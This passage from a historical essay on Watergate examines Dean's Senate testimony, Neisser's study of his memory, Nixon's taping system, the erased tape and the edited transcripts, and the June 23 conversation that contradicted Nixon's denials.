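| Knowing of the Ellsberg break-in before his own investigation | False by his own dates: Dean told him on 17 March, and he said his investigation began on 21 March |
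| Authorising or encouraging illegal or improper campaign tactics | Hard to test: as Time noticed, he did not deny knowing about them |

Nixon's denial about the burglary has held up better than his other denials, which failed mostly over what he did after the arrests. When he released the June 23 conversation in August 1974, he acknowledged that the new material "may further damage my case".

In May 1973, nobody outside the White House could check Nixon's statement against a recording. Twenty-two leading Republicans in Congress gave him an ovation, but one of his own aides told Time that he "sounded like a common defendant".

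### How the senators tested witnesses

Ervin's committee could subpoena witnesses and documents, and anyone who lied to it under oath risked prosecution for perjury. Witnesses could still refuse to answer by invoking the Fifth Amendment, so the committee gave Dean use immunity, which left prosecutors free to charge him on other evidence.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *1973 Watergate Hearings* (1973), the broadcast of the 28 June session, Dean's lawyer points out that the committee has taken away his client's Fifth Amendment right but not his Sixth Amendment rights, which include the right to a lawyer. Use immunity suited the committee because Dean could no longer refuse to answer on Fifth Amendment grounds but could still be punished for lying.

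In March, Mitchell had told Nixon that the senators would get "everything but the public spectacle". Instead, the witnesses testified on live television, where McCord demonstrated how to tap a telephone. According to UW-Madison's *The Summer of Judgement* (2015), the networks broadcast 319 hours of the hearings, and 85 per cent of the public watched at some point. PBS News Hour's *A Look Back at the Senate Watergate Hearings* puts the total at 250 hours, all of which public television carried.

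The senators and their staff used each witness to test the others. Samuel Dash, the chief counsel, asked Mitchell whether he knew that Dean had rehearsed Magruder's grand jury testimony. Moore, the White House lawyer, said Nixon had seemed unaware of the cover-up on 20 March. Terry Lenzner, a staff lawyer, asked Moore whether he now accepted that he had been wrong, because Nixon had already received information about Strachan. The recording of 13 March later confirmed Lenzner's point.

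The hearings made a selective account much harder to maintain than a written report would have. In March, Dean could have written that one aide after another was "not involved" without facing follow-up questions. A witness before the committee had to answer questions from people who had heard the previous witness and would hear the next one.

### Dean's five days

Dean testified from 25 to 29 June. He began with a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings, and the senators then questioned him for four days. He admitted his own part in the cover-up, saying he had "inherited a situation" when he returned from a trip to the Philippines just after the burglary. He said he had taken instructions from Haldeman and Ehrlichman and carried messages between the White House and the campaign, but had sometimes made suggestions of his own.

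He described four conversations that implicated Nixon:

- **15 September 1972.** Nixon congratulated him on his handling of the case, and Dean left believing that the president was "well aware of what had been going on".
- **27 February 1973.** Dean told Nixon that he had legal problems of his own because he had been involved in obstruction of justice.
- **13 March.** Nixon told him it would be no problem to raise a million dollars for the defendants, and they discussed clemency for Hunt.
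- **21 March.** Dean warned him in the morning of a cancer on the presidency. At a second meeting that afternoon, it became clear to Dean that the cover-up would continue.

Dean also gave the committee documents. One set concerned a request for a special prosecutor by Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman. Dean offered it as evidence that he had worked closely with Haldeman and Ehrlichman on Watergate. Another set dealt with an investigation by Liddy and Hunt in Florida. Dean had already put papers on the 1970 intelligence plan in a safe deposit box and given the keys to Sirica.

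These papers supported Dean's account of how the White House worked, but he had no notes of what Nixon had said to him. He told Senator Daniel Inouye that he had chosen not to make any because the conversations were "very incriminating to the President". He had reconstructed the dates from a log of his meetings and from newspaper clippings, which reminded him of what he had been doing at the time. When Inouye asked whether he had always been able to recall conversations from many months before, Dean said that people tend to remember what a president tells them.

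### What did the president know?

Senator Baker questioned Dean on 28 June, saying he wanted to test "not the credibility of your testimony but the quality of the evidence". He asked Dean to separate what he had heard Nixon say from his own conclusions. Baker summed up his purpose in a question that became famous: what did the president know, and when did he know it?

At the time, Baker's question about what Nixon knew and when he knew it was at least as useful to Nixon's defence as to his accusers, although people often remember it as an accusation. It helped the defence because Dean's evidence about September 1972 rested largely on impressions. When Baker asked for Nixon's exact words about the indictments, Dean said that Nixon had been pleased they had stopped with Liddy. Baker pressed him, and Dean conceded that this was "an inference of mine", drawn from Nixon's compliments.

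Baker then suggested that Dean had inferred Nixon's knowledge from the conversation as a whole, and Dean agreed. When Baker said there had been no direct statement about the cover-up, Dean answered that there was nothing "other than as I have recited".

Nixon and Haldeman had been the only other people at the September meeting. Baker said the committee would test Dean's account against Haldeman's testimony and, he hoped, against statements by the president, though he did not think the senators could compel Nixon to testify. Baker's question was the right one, but the only two men who could contradict Dean were Nixon and a close ally of his.

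### The White House reply

Nixon's staff blamed the cover-up on people who had already left. *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities, June 27, 1973 (2/2)* (WPA Film Library, 1973) shows the broadcaster Robert MacNeil telling viewers that the remaining White House staff held Dean, Magruder and Mitchell responsible. This was close to the fallback Ehrlichman had proposed in March, except that the White House had no Dean report to rely on.

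The White House also sent the committee questions for Dean, and Inouye put them to him. They raised some real difficulties with his account:

- If Nixon already knew of the cover-up in September, why did Dean need to tell him in February that he had obstructed justice? Dean replied that Nixon had just described Haldeman and Ehrlichman as "principals" in the matter, and he had wanted Nixon to know that he was one too.
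- In May *Newsweek* had reported that Nixon was astonished to learn from Dean, on 21 March, that there had never been a White House investigation. Why was this missing from his testimony? A president who was astonished in March could hardly have known everything in September. Dean said that he had not discussed the substance of his testimony with the magazine.
- Dean said that his deputy, Fred Fielding, had known nothing of the conspiracy. If so close a colleague could be ignorant, how could he assume that the president knew? Dean answered that he could not say how many people knew, but he was certain about who had given him instructions.

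The questions did not weaken Dean's main charge. The WPA Film Library's *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities, June 28, 1973* (1973) records MacNeil saying on 28 June that if anyone discredited Dean, it would not be the committee.

A year later Nixon's lawyers formally made the argument about September in their submission to the House Judiciary Committee. They wrote that the charge rested "exclusively on the testimony of Dean", that Dean had called it an "inference", and that he had admitted having no personal knowledge of what Nixon knew. The first point was out of date, because two months earlier Nixon had published a transcript of the September meeting that included his praise for Dean. The second is fair, but the third goes further than Dean's answers to Baker.

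The lawyers had a better argument about Dean's candour. On 2 November 1973 he told prosecutors that he had shredded two notebooks from Hunt's safe that January. According to Petersen, Dean had said in April that he did not recall any such notebooks. Dean, who had done most to expose the president's partial disclosures, had therefore held something back himself, but it concerned his own destruction of evidence and had no direct bearing on what Nixon knew.

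### Before the tapes

By mid-July the committee had heard a detailed accusation from Dean but very little to confirm what he said about Nixon. According to American Heritage, only Dean had made serious charges connecting the break-in to the Oval Office, and men of greater stature in the White House sharply disputed them.

Mitchell testified on 10 July that he did not believe Nixon had known about the cover-up. He agreed with Dash that this opinion came largely from his faith in the president. He said he had not told Nixon what he had learned within days of the burglary because he expected Nixon to act on it, which would hurt the campaign. He had therefore thought it best "to keep the lid on through the election".

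Moore's testimony was more awkward for Dean. He testified on 12 July that Nixon had urged both of them on 20 March to get the whole story out. Outside the office, Moore asked Dean whether he had told the president about the things worrying him, such as Hunt's demand. Dean said he had not. Moore urged him to, and Dean did so the next morning.

Moore seems to have been telling the truth, but he wrongly took Nixon's talk of openness as proof of ignorance. That same evening, Nixon told Dean to make his statement "very incomplete". Dean and Moore had both judged what Nixon knew from how he behaved and reached opposite conclusions.

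Four days after Moore's first appearance, Butterfield disclosed that Nixon had been recording his conversations. Until then, the dispute had been between Dean's memory and Nixon's denials.

### Neisser's comparison

The recordings also made it possible to check Dean's memory. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the Cornell University psychologist Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two meetings, on 15 September 1972 and 21 March 1973, with the published transcripts. He looked for agreement at three levels: the exact words, the gist of the conversation and the underlying situation.

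Dean remembered the September 1972 meeting poorly. He had testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that Haldeman had kept the president informed, praised Dean's work and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean recalled answering that he could not take the credit and that the cover-up might one day unravel. Neisser found that "hardly a word" of this was true of the opening conversation. Dean gave no such warning, and later in the meeting he told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did eventually praise him for stopping leaks, in a striking phrase that Dean had forgotten.

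Baker's cross-examination had not exposed these errors. Dean was cautious at first and said he could not recall whether Nixon had mentioned the White House staff. As Baker kept asking for exact language, Dean became more definite and eventually said one of the compliments was close to Nixon's actual words. He also insisted he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that does not appear in the transcript. Neisser thought the hard questioning might even have made Dean more believable.

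Dean's account of 21 March was much more accurate, at least for the first hour. Neisser thought this was because Dean had planned what he would tell Nixon and had probably gone over it many times since. Even so, Dean added to his most famous line when he told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president himself. That warning is not in the transcript.

Dean remembered almost nothing of what happened after Haldeman joined him and Nixon. He wrongly dated Nixon's remarks about raising a million dollars to 13 March, and added that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning towards Haldeman as he spoke. The transcript for that day contains no such remarks. Dean also misdated his own joke about having learned how to launder money.

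Neisser did not think Dean was lying, because the real conversations were just as incriminating as the ones he described. He argued that Dean had combined many similar experiences into single vivid scenes, and he coined the word "repisodic" for memories of this kind. Dean remembered the million dollars because Nixon had talked about it several times, but he attached it to the wrong meeting. Dean's vanity distorted the details, usually by making him more important or far-sighted than he had been. But Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it and wanted it to succeed.

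The study has limits, some of which Neisser pointed out himself. It covers one witness and two conversations, and he knew before he started that the trials had vindicated Dean. He also relied on the White House's published transcripts, which appeared to him to be unedited for these two meetings. But they omitted the swearing, and the House Judiciary Committee's transcribers heard some passages differently. A better transcript might therefore make a few of Dean's wording errors look smaller, though it could hardly explain why he misdated a conversation by eight days.

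That mistake mattered to Baker's question because if Nixon had offered to raise a million dollars on 13 March, he could not have first learned of the payments on 21 March, as he claimed. Dean was wrong on this point, though other passages on the recordings cast doubt on Nixon's claim.

Neisser's findings suggest that testimony is good at revealing broadly what a partial disclosure left out, including who took part and what they were trying to do, but much less reliable on exact words and dates. Several of Nixon's denials depended on these details. He denied only that he had known about the payments or the Ellsberg break-in before his own investigation. Dean could persuade people that the statement was misleading, but his memory could not establish what Nixon had known on a particular day.

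Dean's testimony was still valuable because investigators learned from it which conversations mattered. Without a recording, they would probably have had to choose between a confident witness who was wrong about many details and a president whose denials were carefully worded.

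## July 1973 to July 1974: the taping system and the partial release of the tapes

Dean told the senators he suspected Nixon of recording a conversation with him in the Executive Office Building on 15 April 1973. Nixon had walked to a corner of the room and lowered his voice, as if to keep a microphone from picking up his words. The committee's staff followed up on Dean's suspicion when they interviewed Butterfield on 13 July.

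### The recording system

Hughes points out in *Nixon's First Week of Taping* that every president since Franklin Roosevelt had kept some kind of secret recording equipment in the White House. Nixon had Lyndon Johnson's machines removed in January 1969 but changed his mind two years later. In *The Nixon White House Tapes* (1988), an article based on an interview, Haldeman gave three reasons: visitors misreported what the president had told them, Nixon wanted to meet foreign leaders without his own interpreter, and he would need material for his memoirs. Nixon had tried note-takers but disliked having them in the room.

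Over the weekend of 13 and 14 February 1971, Secret Service technicians hid five microphones in the Oval Office desk and two in the lamps beside the fireplace, and ran the wires to two Sony tape recorders in a locked basement cabinet. The system also covered the Cabinet Room from the start. In April the technicians added Nixon's office in the Executive Office Building and several telephones, and in May 1972 they added his lodge at Camp David.

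Earlier presidents had turned their Oval Office recorders on and off with a switch. Nixon wanted a switch too, but Haldeman told him he would forget to use it, and privately thought him too clumsy with machinery. They chose a system that was automatic everywhere except the Cabinet Room. When the Secret Service registered that Nixon had entered one of the other rooms, the recorder went on standby, and any sound then started the tape.

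Because of that choice, Nixon could not record only the conversations he wanted. On the first day of taping, he said, "I will not be transcribed." At first only Nixon, Haldeman, Haldeman's assistants Higby and Butterfield, and a few technicians knew about the microphones. Dean, Mitchell and Colson did not. Haldeman wrote that he and Nixon soon stopped thinking about them. By July 1973 the machines had recorded 3,432 hours, according to Hughes.

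### Butterfield's answer

Butterfield later said he had decided not to reveal the system unless someone asked him "a very direct question", which he thought highly unlikely. Donald Sanders, a lawyer for the committee's Republicans, asked him whether Dean could have been right about the taping. Sanders was hoping to find something that would prove Nixon innocent. Butterfield told him about the system and repeated his answer on live television on 16 July. Two days later the White House shut the recorders down.

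Until the taping system became known in July 1973, each side could adjust its story to fit the known evidence, as Ehrlichman's fallback of March 1973 required. The recordings were made before the men had settled on a story or knew which facts would matter. A prosecutor could check any later account against them, including Dean's.

Haldeman showed how useful the tapes could be while only one side could hear them. According to Time's *Why Those Tapes Were Made*, he took out 22 tapes on 25 April 1973 and returned them that day, then took them again on 26 April and kept them until 2 May, two days after he resigned. At the end of July he told the senators that he had listened to the recording of 21 March, and swore that Nixon had said they could raise a million dollars, "but it would be wrong". Nixon had said something was wrong while discussing clemency, not the money. A jury later heard the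 tape and convicted Haldeman of perjury.

### Why Nixon did not destroy the tapes

Nixon argued in his memoirs that keeping the tapes proved his innocence. If he had been a knowing conspirator, he wrote, he would have recognised in 1973 that they contained "fatally damaging" conversations and that he had to destroy them.

A recording from 9 April 1973 weakens that argument. History News Network's *How a Nixon Lawyer Fell Out of Love with Tricky Dick*, an excerpt from a review of a book by Dean, quotes Nixon telling Haldeman, "I think we should destroy them." Nixon said he would never have time to listen to them all, but also that he did not want to keep "the discussions we've had in this room about Watergate". Haldeman objected that the tapes documented the opening to China, and both men worried that Kissinger would claim too much credit for it in his memoirs. They agreed to record only foreign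 policy discussions in future, but nobody carried out the order.

Haldeman's 1988 article says the conversation of 9 April was about removing the machines and then about converting them to operate by a switch. It does not mention the proposal to destroy the tapes.

Nixon had another chance to destroy the tapes in July. He was in hospital with pneumonia when Butterfield testified. Nobody had yet issued a subpoena, and his aides argued for days about what to do. Leonard Garment, one of Nixon's lawyers, recalled in a memoir described in The Roanoke Times (1997) that he warned the others that even if Nixon could not be indicted for destroying evidence, the people who helped him could be. The aides agreed that destroying the tapes would be unlawful, because the Senate committee had made clear that it would ask for them. Nixon then consulted Haldeman, who said the favourable passages were his "best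 defense".

Garment came to think that the legal advice had been right and the political advice disastrous. Time disagreed about the law, saying in 1974 that destroying the tapes before a subpoena would have been embarrassing but not criminal. The magazine also suggested that Nixon had kept them to discredit a hostile witness, and quoted a White House source who insisted that Nixon never thought he would have to give any up.

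These explanations fit together fairly well. Nixon knew the tapes contained things he did not want others to hear, but he also thought parts of them would help him, and he expected executive privilege to let him decide which parts came out. Destroying the tapes would have looked like a confession and left him with only his word against Dean's.

### The refusal and the Stennis proposal

On 23 July Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor appointed in May to take over the Watergate case, subpoenaed nine recordings. Nixon refused, claiming executive privilege, which he had waived in May for his aides' testimony. In August Sirica ordered him to produce the tapes for private inspection, and the court of appeals upheld the order on 12 October.

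A week later Nixon offered a compromise. The White House would write summaries of the recordings, and Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, would listen to the tapes and confirm that the summaries were accurate. Cox would have to promise not to seek any more recordings or notes of presidential conversations. Stennis was 72, known to be hard of hearing, and still recovering from being shot by robbers in January.

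Like the plan of 22 March, the proposal would have given investigators a White House document instead of the evidence, in exchange for fewer questions. This time Nixon also offered an outside check, but he chose the person who would make it. Ervin and Baker accepted at first, though Ervin later said he had expected transcripts, not summaries.

Cox could not accept so easily, because he had to prove cases in court, where a judge might refuse to admit a summary as evidence and a defendant could demand the original. He also thought he had no right to promise to stop looking for evidence. He explained this at a televised news conference on Saturday 20 October.

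That evening Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate he would protect the prosecutor's independence, so he resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line at the Justice Department, carried out the order. Newspapers called the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

The public sent a flood of telegrams to Washington, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. On 23 October his lawyer told Sirica that Nixon would surrender the nine recordings after all. Nixon's attempt to withhold them had led to an impeachment inquiry. He also had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who soon wanted more tapes.

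### Two missing recordings

On 31 October the White House announced that two of the nine recordings did not exist. One was of a telephone call between Nixon and Mitchell on 20 June 1972, three days after the arrests. The other was of Nixon's meeting with Dean on 15 April 1973, at which Dean had suspected a hidden recorder.

There were plausible explanations for both. Nixon had made the call from a telephone that was not connected to the system. The White House said the tape had run out before the April meeting, which took place on a Sunday. Hughes notes that the technicians did not change the reels at weekends and that the machines sometimes ran out of tape on Sundays.

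But Nixon had known for a month that the telephone call was missing. In *Proposed Outline for Use in Questioning Richard Nixon*, a memorandum for the special prosecutor's office, Denny (1975) cites grand jury testimony by Stephen Bull, the aide who located the recordings. On 29 September Bull told Nixon at Camp David that he could not find the call, and Nixon immediately replied that the telephone was not on the system. Three weeks later, Nixon offered to have Stennis verify summaries of the nine recordings. He would have been easier to believe if he had told the court about the missing call in September.

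### The 18½-minute gap

At Camp David that weekend, Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, had begun transcribing the tape of 20 June 1972, which contained Nixon's first meetings with Ehrlichman and Haldeman after the arrests. Haig sent her a message wrongly saying that the subpoena covered only the conversation with Ehrlichman.

On 1 October, back in Washington, Woods received a new machine, a Uher 5000 with a foot pedal. She testified that she was checking the start of Haldeman's conversation when the telephone rang. She talked for no more than five minutes and heard a loud buzz when she returned. She told Nixon she might have erased part of the tape by keeping her foot on the pedal. He assured her it did not matter because nobody had subpoenaed that part.

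Woods first testified about the tapes on 8 November and did not mention the accident. Asked how she had made sure not to damage them, she answered, "I used my head. It's the only one I've got." The White House lawyers discovered on 14 November that the buzz lasted 18½ minutes and told Sirica a week later. American Heritage notes that Nixon had just assured Republican governors that there would be no more "bombshells".

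Haldeman's notes of the meeting show that he and Nixon discussed the break-in and a public relations "counterattack". According to Denny, the buzz covered only the part of the conversation about Watergate.

Six experts in acoustics and sound engineering examined the tape for the court. Their report of 15 January 1974, reproduced with Denny's memorandum, relied mainly on magnetic marks that the recorder had left whenever somebody started or stopped it. The experts made these marks visible and measured them. They reached several conclusions:

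- Somebody had erased the conversation in at least five separate segments, and perhaps as many as nine.
- Each segment required a person to operate the controls by hand, whether or not they also used the pedal.
- The machine was almost certainly the one Woods had used.
- The buzz came from the electrical supply, with a basic tone of 60 cycles a second.
- The tape appeared to be the original, and it contained no splices.
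- The erased section had probably contained speech. In three places the machine had missed a fragment lasting less than a second, but nobody could make out the words.

These findings ruled out a single slip during a telephone call. They did not show who had erased the tape or prove that the erasure was deliberate, though five or more accidents in a row over the same conversation would be hard to believe. Haig suggested that a "sinister force" might be responsible.

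The American Spectator's *The 18½ Minute Gap in Watergate Recording* defends Woods by describing how Fred Buzhardt, a White House lawyer, and a National Security Agency specialist reproduced the buzz on her recorder, which suggested that the machine was at fault. The experts had also traced the buzz to the machine and its power supply. A faulty recorder could explain the noise, but not why someone had worked the controls repeatedly.

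Time's *A Telltale Tape Deepens Nixon's Dilemma* reported that, if the White House's records were accurate, only three people were known to have had access to both the tape and the machine. American Heritage wrote more than two decades later that too many people had handled the tape for anyone to identify the culprit. The National Archives later considered trying to recover the erased speech. In 2002 it sent out test tapes that staff had recorded on an original White House Sony and erased on Woods's Uher, to see whether anyone could restore them without damage. After five individuals or companies tried, the archivist decided not to go further.

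### The edited transcripts

On 11 April 1974 the House Judiciary Committee, which was considering impeachment, subpoenaed recordings of 42 conversations. Nixon went on television on 29 April with a stack of binders beside him and announced that he would release transcripts instead. The White House published 1,254 pages of them the next day.

An introductory summary, reprinted in the White House's *The Nixon Tapes* (1974), set out the editing rules. The staff had removed swear words "in the interest of good taste", descriptions of other people, and material "not relating to the President's conduct". Peter Rodino, the committee's chairman, and its senior Republican could listen to the tapes to check that nothing relevant was missing. Nixon also offered to answer written questions under oath.

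Nixon's offer repeated the Stennis proposal, but with longer documents and two people checking them against the tapes instead of one. Nixon's staff still decided what was relevant to his conduct. Rodino wanted the committee's lawyers to hear the tapes as well. On 1 May the committee voted 20 to 18 to tell Nixon that he had not complied with the subpoena.

The summary argued that the transcripts cleared Nixon and discredited Dean, who had put the talk of a million dollars on the wrong day. It stated that on 21 March Nixon had "rejected the payment of $120,000 or any other sum". But in the transcript published with it, Nixon says of Hunt's demand, "you have no choice but to come up with the $120,000". The summary's account of that meeting omits the line.

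### Two versions of the same conversations

The House Judiciary Committee already had recordings of eight of the conversations, so its staff could make their own transcripts. The committee published the transcripts on 9 July 1974, with a comparison of selected passages.

| Conversation | White House version | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 1972, on the *Washington Post* | Nothing | Nixon says the paper will have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licence |
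| 13 March 1973, on whether it is too late for full disclosure | Dean answers, "Yes, I think it is"; Nixon's next words are partly "(inaudible)" | Nixon first answers himself, "Yes, it is", and says the idea is "going to have to be rejected" |
| 21 March, morning, on paying Hunt | Nixon calls it "the prime thing" and says to get it done | Nixon calls it "a buy time thing" and says to get it done, "but fast" |
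| 21 March, morning, on testifying to a grand jury | "You can say I can't recall" | "Just be damned sure you say I don't" remember |
| 21 March, afternoon, after a warning that the president would look guilty of a cover-up | "That isn't the point" | "That's the point" |
| 22 March, on Mitchell's advice about executive privilege | "in order to get off the coverup line" | "In order to get on with the coverup plan" |
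| 22 March, on the Dean report | Dean: "It's not an absolute hang out" | Ehrlichman: "It's a modified limited hang out" |
| 22 March, Nixon to Mitchell | Nothing | "I want you all to stonewall it" |

The clearest case of deliberate omission is the earliest conversation. The White House had given transcripts of seven of the eight conversations to the special prosecutor in January and to the House Judiciary Committee in March. According to the committee's footnotes, in those versions Nixon threatens the *Post* and says of its lawyer, Edward Bennett Williams, that they are going to "fix" him. Both passages are missing from the version published in April, so somebody removed them after the White House staff had transcribed them.

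They might have defended the cut about Williams under their rule on descriptions of other people. That rule does not cover the remarks about the television licence, because a president who talks about using a government licence to make trouble for a newspaper is describing his own conduct.

The White House left the end of the 22 March conversation out of all its versions, which is also hard to excuse. The missing portion takes up about five printed pages and includes Nixon's remarks to Mitchell about stonewalling and containment. It begins while Dean is still in the room, assuring Nixon, "You're not hiding anything," so the omission cannot be explained by a typist stopping when the main meeting broke up. Poor sound cannot explain it either, because the committee's staff could make out most of the missing portion.

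Many of the other differences look like honest mistakes. Hughes explains that the machines were cheap, ran slowly to save tape, and combined all seven Oval Office microphones on one track. They also took a second or so to reach full speed, so they could miss the first few words after a silence. The desk microphones clearly picked up the noise of coffee cups and tapping fingers. By one estimate from the National Archives, an hour of tape can take 100 hours to transcribe.

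The White House typists made some nonsensical mistakes, including two that did not help Nixon. When Dean gave "lack of alternatives" as the reason for a change of mind, they typed "Lack of a candidate". When Ehrlichman said that the Secret Service or a policeman had telephoned him about the burglary, they typed that the Secret Service "has been bugged".

The difference between the two versions of the "coverup" remark could easily be a mishearing too. "Off" and "on" sound alike in a noisy room, and so do "line" and "plan". The White House wording also fits Mitchell's argument better, so the committee's famous version is weak evidence that Nixon had a plan by that name.

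The typists may have misheard "modified" as well. Where the committee's staff heard Ehrlichman's joke, the White House transcript has Dean adding, "It's not an absolute hang out". The two remarks have a similar rhythm and much the same meaning. Someone trying to hide the joke would have had little reason to leave in "limited hang out", which appears in both versions.

In the passages about Hunt, the White House transcript kept the most damaging point, that Nixon saw no choice about paying the $120,000, but left out "buy time" and "but fast", which showed why he wanted to pay and how urgently. A little later, the transcript reads "(Expletive deleted), get it." Nixon's defenders read this as part of a hypothetical discussion. Jaworski heard "Well, for Christ's sake, get it" on the tape and took it as a direct order. The committee's version is slightly less damaging to Nixon than the White House's,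 because it joins these words to a broken sentence about how to deliver the money.

Other changes are more suspicious because they shift responsibility. On 13 March, Nixon rejects full disclosure in one version, while in the other he asks about it and Dean rejects it. On 21 March, an instruction to forget becomes a statement about what a witness is allowed to say. In the same conversation, Dean says he gathers that LaRue leaves cash in mailboxes, but the White House version has him say, "I got it to LaRue by just leaving it in mail boxes", which makes Dean the courier.

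Any one of these differences could be an accident. If all of them were accidental, they would probably hurt Nixon about as often as they helped him. The published comparison cannot settle whether they were, because the committee's staff chose the passages and did not list every difference. Rodino wrote in the foreword that the comparison contained no conclusions about the reasons for the differences.

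Haldeman came to believe that nobody could make a completely accurate transcript of the tapes. He had a motive for saying this, since he had gone to prison because of one, but the committee's own transcripts are full of the word "unintelligible". The difficulty of transcribing the tapes was a good reason to give investigators the recordings, which they could replay and argue about.

### The reaction of Nixon's own side

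The edited transcripts hurt Nixon two months before anyone could compare them with the committee's. The *Chicago Tribune*, a Republican newspaper that had supported him for years, printed the whole text on 1 May and on 9 May called for him to leave office by resignation or impeachment. The *Omaha World-Herald*, another conservative paper, also called on him to resign.

Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, called the conversations shabby, disgusting and immoral. John Rhodes, the House Republican leader, said that Nixon should consider resigning. Both men had defended Nixon before. In January, Scott had said he had seen evidence that would clear Nixon, based on transcripts the White House had shown him.

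They were reacting to what the White House had left in the transcripts. Nixon and his aides talked at length about hush money, perjury and whom to sacrifice, and hardly ever asked what would be right. The editors had replaced the swearing with "expletive deleted", which appeared so often that it drew more attention than the swearing might have. According to American Heritage, the transcripts also made Dean's testimony seem much more credible, although the White House had published them partly to discredit him.

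The White House seems to have judged relevance as a lawyer would, by whether a passage proved a particular crime. Republicans who had trusted Nixon read the transcripts more broadly, to see whether he had behaved like an innocent man. Almost every page bore on that question, so no cuts could have made the transcripts safe to release. When the committee published its versions in July, the passages missing from the White House transcripts gave Nixon's critics a new example of concealment.

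The published conversations began on 15 September 1972 and left out the three months after the arrests. The House committee's April subpoena had concentrated on early 1973, but Jaworski had subpoenaed recordings of 64 more conversations, including three from 23 June 1972, for the trial of Mitchell, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and others. By July his demand was before the Supreme Court.

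## July 1974 to 2026: the full tapes, the verdicts and the dispute over them

On 1 March 1974 a grand jury had charged Mitchell, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and four others over the cover-up. It had also named Nixon as a co-conspirator without charging him. Jaworski subpoenaed tapes for their trial on 18 April. He could give the time, place and participants of each conversation because the White House had handed over its own appointment records. Nixon asked Sirica to cancel the subpoena, but Sirica refused on 20 May. The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the court of appeals.

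### United States v. Nixon

The Court ruled 8–0 against Nixon on 24 July. Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion. William Rehnquist, who had worked under Mitchell at the Justice Department, took no part.

Nixon's lawyers argued that the courts had no authority to decide the dispute, because Jaworski belonged to the executive branch and a president decides what evidence that branch will use. In *U.S. v. Nixon*, Burger (1974) answered that a Justice Department regulation allowed Jaworski to contest executive privilege in court, and that the government had to obey the regulation while it remained in force. Bork had issued the regulation after dismissing Cox, and it also barred Nixon from removing Jaworski without the agreement of eight congressional leaders.

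The lawyers also claimed that the privilege was absolute. Burger accepted that presidents need frank advice and that the privilege has a basis in the Constitution. But Nixon had not said that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets. He had claimed only a general interest in confidentiality, and for such claims Burger set out a test:

- A court starts by presuming that the president's conversations are privileged.
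- The prosecutor must identify particular conversations and show that they are probably relevant, admissible and necessary to a pending criminal case.
- If he does, the general claim "must yield to the demonstrated, specific need for evidence".
- The judge then examines the material in private, gives the prosecutor what is relevant and admissible, and returns the rest under seal.

Burger doubted that advisers would become less candid because a criminal court might occasionally call for their conversations. He also wrote that criminal justice would fail if courts judged cases on "a partial or speculative presentation of the facts". Under the Stennis proposal and in the edited transcripts, Nixon's staff had decided what was relevant, but the ruling gave that decision to Sirica.

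Burger's opinion did not decide whether Congress or a party to a civil lawsuit could obtain records of a president's conversations, so it did not establish that Ervin's committee or the House had been entitled to the tapes.

### The June 23 conversation

Nixon and Haldeman discussed the investigation three times on 23 June 1972, six days after the arrests. In the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript of the morning meeting, Haldeman told Nixon that "the FBI is not under control". He said agents were tracing the burglars' money through the bank, and the investigation was leading "in some directions we don't want it to go". He also mentioned a Miami informant who knew about film developed for Barker that showed Democratic Party documents.

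Haldeman proposed that Vernon Walters, the deputy director of the CIA, telephone Gray and tell him to "stay the hell out of this". He said Mitchell had recommended the plan and Dean had endorsed it. Gray wanted to help, Haldeman said, but had no basis for stopping the investigation. The call would give him one that the agents would believe, because they already suspected a CIA operation.

Nixon asked whose name the FBI had found. Haldeman said it was Kenneth Dahlberg, whose $25,000 cheque had gone to Barker. He confirmed that the money was traceable to the campaign's finance committee, and said agents could also trace money from Texas donors through a Mexican bank. Nixon wondered whether the donors could say that the Cubans had approached them. Haldeman replied that this would mean "relying on more and more people all the time", which the CIA plan would avoid, and Nixon said, "All right.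 Fine."

Haldeman had identified the weakness that would destroy the cover-up the following spring. His remedy made that weakness worse, because the directors of two agencies and their deputies could now testify about what the White House had asked them to do.

Nixon then asked whether Mitchell had known about the burglary. Haldeman thought he had, though perhaps not in detail. Nixon guessed that Liddy was responsible and said they would not "second-guess Mitchell and the rest". He told Haldeman to call in Helms and Walters and "play it tough".

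Later in the meeting Nixon suggested that Haldeman warn the CIA that the case might reopen "the whole Bay of Pigs thing", the agency's failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Hunt and some of the burglars had been connected with the invasion. Haldeman should not lie to the extent of denying any involvement, but should describe the affair as a "comedy of errors". The CIA should then ask the FBI, for the good of the country, not to go "any further into this case".

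Nixon and Haldeman spoke again at 1:04 p.m., shortly before Haldeman met the CIA's leaders, Helms and Walters. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, Nixon did not want them to think "our concern is political", but he "wouldn't tell them it is not political". This was a limited hangout nine months before his aides used the term. Haldeman could mislead Helms and Walters about why he was asking without directly lying.

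Haldeman was back by 2:20 and reported that Helms had already told Gray that the FBI had not run into a CIA operation. Helms was willing to help but wanted to know the reason, and Haldeman had given him only generalities about the Bay of Pigs. In the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript, Haldeman assures Nixon that they had not mentioned any political interest and says Walters will call Gray.

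Walters did so that day. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in the later criminal case, found in *U.S. v. Haldeman* (1976) that the plan delayed by about two weeks the FBI's interviews with the two men who had handled the cheques. On 5 July Gray told Walters the interviews would go ahead unless the CIA objected in writing. Walters instead gave him a memorandum saying the agency had no interest in the matter.

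The recording contradicted almost every general account that Nixon had given of his own conduct.

| Date | What Nixon told the public | What the June 23 conversation shows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 1973 | Others had hidden the facts from him until March | He had approved a plan to hide facts from the FBI within a week of the arrests |
| 22 May 1973 | He limited the FBI's inquiry to protect national security | Haldeman proposed the limit because agents were tracing money to the campaign |
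| 15 August 1973 | He had neither known of nor taken part in any cover-up | He did both |
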